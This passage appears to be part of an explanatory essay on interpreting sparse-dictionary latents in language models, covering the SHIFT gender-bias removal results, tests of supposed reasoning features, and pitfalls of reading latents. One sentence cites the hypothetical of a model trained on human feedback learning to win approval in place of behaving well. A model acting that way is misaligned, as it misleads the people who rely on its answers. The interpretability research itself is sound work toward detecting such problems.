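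Reading can also separate mechanisms that have the same effect on $m$. The researchers automatically grouped text from a large corpus by the behaviour it produced in Pythia, and one group contained contexts in which the next word was "to". One latent promoted "to" after words such as "asked", and another promoted it after the object of a verb, as in "direct the user to". Because $m$ was the probability of the next word, it could not distinguish these two mechanisms.

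### Removing gender from the classifier

The researchers applied this method to short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

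Their procedure for removing the bias is called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They first found a circuit made up of the nodes with the largest effects on the classifier's loss on the training biographies. Pythia's circuit contained 67 of the roughly 620,000 latents in its dictionaries, and Gemma's contained 46 latents. For each latent, the researchers read the passages from a large text corpus that activated it most strongly and looked at the tokens it promoted. They judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies. They set these latents to zero and, in an optional final step, retrained the linear classifier on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

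In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%. The worst-group column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst group |
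|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
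| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Classifier trained on all four groups | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Because the four groups are equally large, we can use the profession accuracy $P$ and the gender accuracy $G$ to calculate the classifier's average accuracy at predicting profession, which is $P + G - 50$ for people who fit the training pattern and $P - G + 50$ for people who didn't. The original Pythia classifier correctly classified 99.3% of male professors and female nurses but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, these figures were 95.1% and 91.1%. This is close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on all four groups, although SHIFT never used a label that separated profession from gender.

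In Gemma, the ablation alone reduced the classifier's accuracy on male professors and female nurses, the groups it had been trained on, from 99.6% to 77.5%. Retraining raised overall profession accuracy from 76% to 95% while changing only the linear classifier, so most of the information about profession must have survived in the ablated activations. SHIFT did worse on Gemma than the concept bottleneck before retraining, but better afterwards. The concept bottleneck is a baseline that classifies each biography only by how similar its activation is to a set of concept vectors.

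### How much the human judgement contributed

The best comparison for the human judgement is a baseline that used gender labels to choose latents. The researchers used the balanced data to find the latents in the circuit that contributed most to gender accuracy, then ablated the same number as the readers had. Ablating either set had similar effects, so reading was about as good as using labels for finding the latents that carried gender.

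However, most of the selection happened before anyone read anything. Any two choices of 43 latents from 46 must share at least 40, and any two choices of 55 from 67 must share at least 43, so the human choice and the label-based choice could hardly have differed much. In Gemma, the readers in effect chose which three of the 46 latents to keep.

The random control doesn't settle this question, because it apparently drew from whole dictionaries, where most latents are inactive on any given biography. A more informative control would have removed 43 of the circuit's 46 latents at random, or all 46. If either had worked as well as SHIFT, reading would have added little.

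The researchers needed a behaviour to measure in order to make the shortlist. Without the classifier's loss, they would have had to read hundreds of thousands of latents or guess which ones mattered. The measure also limits what a reader can find. If a classifier relied on an unintended cue that appeared in only a few biographies, the corresponding latent's average effect might fall below the threshold, and nobody would read it.

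The judgement was also unusually easy, because most people agree on which words indicate gender. The researchers had built the training data around gender themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that someone unaware of the bias would have found it. The paper's motivation includes a harder case, in which a model trained on human feedback might learn to win approval instead of behaving well. If approved answers and good answers coincide in training, a reader would have to decide whether a latent represents approval or good behaviour, and the activating passages might look the same for both.

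### Latents that separate reasoning text from other text

Reasoning is also hard to recognise from activating passages. Many researchers look for "reasoning features" by contrastive selection. They compare latents' activations on text that works through a problem step by step with their activations on other text, and keep the latents with the largest difference.

Ma and colleagues tested this practice on six models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families. They took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from worked solutions or similar reasoning data, and another 1,000 from general text. They recorded each latent's highest activation in each passage, then ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$ (an effect size, the difference between the two sets' means divided by their pooled standard deviation) and kept the top 100.

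Of the 22 configurations, 14 combined a model and layer with one of two reasoning datasets, six did the same for additional models, and two used other rankings. In the two Gemma 3 models, the two datasets' lists of 100 latents had only 11 to 32 in common. If the selected latents tracked reasoning in general, the lists should have been similar.

To test whether the latents responded to surface cues, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which each latent was most active and inserted them into ordinary text. They tried eight methods. The simplest put three tokens in front of a passage, while others scattered tokens through the text, replaced words or added pairs and triples of tokens. For each latent, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and used the method that had the strongest effect.

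Insertion raised activation by an effect size of at least 0.2 for 45% to 90% of the latents in the 14 main configurations, and for 43% to 96% across all 22. An effect size of 0.2 is small. If we count only effects of 0.8 or more, the range is 1% to 66%, with the lowest figures in the Gemma 2 models. In one Gemma 3 configuration, inserted tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, almost the same as the 558 for reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, well short of the 144 for reasoning text.

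Even a large effect doesn't prove that a latent detects only words. Suppose a latent's activation increases by 1 when "wait" appears and by another 1 when the text contains a deduction. Inserting "wait" would raise the activation, and the test would classify the latent as driven by tokens, although it also responds to deduction. Ma and colleagues accept that such mixed latents may exist.

They also give a mathematical reason why sparse dictionaries might favour cues. In their model, a reasoning passage has a constant part, the cue, such as a recurring word, and a part that varies from passage to passage and spreads over many directions. The sparsity penalty sets coordinates smaller than $\lambda/2$ in size to zero and shrinks larger ones by $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda = 0.4$ and the cue has strength 1, the cue shrinks to 0.8 and retains 64% of its squared length. If the varying part also has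 a typical length of 1, spread over 100 directions, its coordinates are typically about 0.1. Most of them are therefore set to zero, and the varying part retains only about 1.2% of its squared length.

This explains how a dictionary could keep a cue and lose the rest, but only under the assumption that reasoning passages have nothing else in common. If the language model also had a direction for deduction itself, with a similar strength in each passage, then by the same calculation the dictionary would keep that direction too.

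### Counterexamples from a language model

Some latents did not respond to inserted tokens. For up to 20 of these per configuration, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. They gave it the latent's top tokens and some reasoning passages marked with the activation on each token. Gemini proposed a description of the latent and wrote two kinds of test:

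- **False positives** are passages without reasoning that fit the description. They count if the latent's activation exceeds half its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
- **False negatives** are paraphrases of the passages that activated the latent most. They are supposed to keep the reasoning and change the wording, and they count if the activation stays below 5% of the same maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each had worked. It then used all the results to classify the latent. It classified none of the 248 latents in the main configurations, and none of the 126 in the others, as genuine reasoning features. Gemini finished within two rounds in three quarters of the 153 cases with reported round counts, so examples that worked were usually easy to find.

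One latent shows why both kinds of counterexample are useful. It had seemed to respond to someone planning a solution, with phrases such as "I first needed to consider", but it also activated on an account of stocking a break room with coffee and untangling cables. When Gemini restated a subtraction problem about stickers without the first-person narration, the latent barely activated, although the arithmetic was the same.

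But some of the other counterexamples are debatable. One supposedly non-reasoning passage begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated". The speaker looks up the recommended pressure and works out which tyre is low, which many people would call reasoning. Another counterexample paraphrases a passage in which someone works out how to answer a question about AI research. The paraphrase keeps the conclusion that generative AI is advancing rapidly but drops the deliberation.

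The same language model also proposed the descriptions, wrote the tests and gave the verdicts. Ma and colleagues do not report trying the procedure on a feature known to track reasoning, so we can't tell whether such a feature would have passed. Their results are strong evidence that many of these latents depend on wording, but weaker evidence that none of them is related to reasoning.

### What the steering test left open

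Ma and colleagues included only a small test of how the latents affect the output. They steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with each of the top three latents at one layer, adding the latent's direction at twice its maximum activation. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three latents. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, it was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with them.

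The abstract describes the changes as minimal, which fits only the third latent. Guessing on GPQA would give about 25%, so the first two results suggest that steering often stopped the model from giving a usable answer. The experiment did not test a random direction of equal length, so any edit of this size might have done the same damage.

Ma and colleagues also argue that better scores would not have shown that a latent represents reasoning. A latent for "wait" could make a model write that word and then check its work, even if the latent carried no information about the problem. By the same argument, a latent that responds only to wording could still strongly affect the answer. Testing whether it does would require an ablation, and Ma and colleagues report none.

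### A procedure for one latent

The two studies suggest how to investigate a latent whose effect nobody knows. Latent 163 at layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, from the study by Ma and colleagues, is a good candidate. The reasoning passages that activate it most strongly contain phrases such as "Initially, I need to examine". Gemini described it as detecting statements of purpose followed by words for sequence and obligation, and found that it also activates on directions for tourists crossing a jungle to a ruined temple. Nobody has reported what happens when this latent is removed, so the outcome in steps 3 and 4 below is invented.

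1. **Read activating and near-miss inputs.** The temple passage contains an opening "To reach", then "first", "need to" and "Then". Any of these could be the cue, so a researcher should change them one at a time and record the activation. It also helps to read passages with middling activation, since the top ones may show only an extreme case.
2. **Ablate the latent over varied text.** The text should include recipes, directions, stories and code as well as mathematics. At each position where the latent is active, remove it and measure the change in the next-token probabilities. Repeat this with 20 other latents that are active on the same passages at similar strength. If latent 163 were no different from them, it would have the largest effect of all 21 only about 5% of the time.
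3. **Read the outputs that changed most.** The reader should see them mixed with outputs from the control ablations, without knowing which are which. Suppose the ablation mostly makes "Then" and "Next" less likely at the start of the following sentence. This would suggest that the latent helps the model to continue a list of steps, which the activating passages alone could not have established.
4. **State a prediction.** For example, ablation will lower the combined probability of "Then" and "Next" by at least 20% in recipes as well as in mathematics. It will not lower accuracy on arithmetic problems whose solutions contain no such words. Someone who thinks that the latent carries out reasoning should expect the opposite result on those problems.
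5. **Test it on new inputs.** These should come from someone who has not seen the earlier results, and should include attempts to make the prediction fail. If it does fail, the revised prediction needs another set of new inputs.

The prediction should name the kinds of text it covers, because a latent's effect can change with the context. The researcher should also repeat the ablation with a second replacement value, in case the result depends on which value is used.

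### Where the procedure fails

A sample can easily miss rare contexts. If a latent affects the output in 1% of the contexts where it is active, a random sample of 64 contexts has a 53% chance of containing none of them. Attribution takes little enough compute to search much more text for promising cases, but the average over those cases doesn't describe the latent's usual effect.

Ablation can also miss a latent's role when another latent carries the same information or later layers compensate. SHIFT partly avoided this problem by removing 55 latents together. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, also ablated sets of latents, choosing those that were more active on more story-like text. Removing 2,529 of them from Gemma-2-2B raised prediction loss more on texts that human raters had scored as more narrative. The rank correlation was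 0.86, compared with 0.07 for ten random sets of the same size.

Part of this difference was inevitable. Ablating the latents that are most active on stories removes more from the activations there, so it can have its largest effects on stories. The random sets don't control for this, because they were drawn from the whole dictionary without matching for activity. Even with a better control, the effect of ablating a set wouldn't show what each latent in it does.

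Some effects appear only in long outputs. Suppose removing a latent gives each token an extra 0.1% chance of taking a story in a new direction. Over 1,000 tokens, the story would change direction at least once 63% of the time, but a test of the next token would barely detect the effect. Liu and colleagues therefore had the ablated models write whole texts, and used two language models to rate how narrative the texts were. Ablating the selected latents in Gemma and Llama lowered the ratings more than random ablation did. Generated texts differ between runs even without ablation, so these tests need many samples. Step 3 also becomes slow when every output is a page long.

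Readers can also see patterns in noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many areas without correcting for multiple tests. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, in which parts of the activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive. The same correction would remove that result. Testing 100 latents with the 20 controls in step 2 has the same problem, since about five latents would come first by chance.

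Close reading is harder to correct, because nobody counts the descriptions that a reader considers and rejects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who found latents that looked interpretable in transformers with random weights. Some of these latents may respond to real patterns in the text, since even a random network's activations depend on its input, but they can't be evidence of anything the network learned. A researcher can measure this risk by giving readers a mix of latents from the trained model and from a randomised copy. If the descriptions are equally convincing for both, a convincing description is not evidence that training gave a latent a role.

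Descriptions written by language models need the same check. Liu and colleagues retrieved automatic descriptions for nearly all of their selected latents and compared them with three elements of narrative: characters, events and the world of the story. The descriptions contained some relevant information but were noisy, and some described only grammar or syntax. A grammatical description may still be correct, because a latent for past-tense verbs would be more active on stories, just as a latent for "I need to" is more active on worked solutions.
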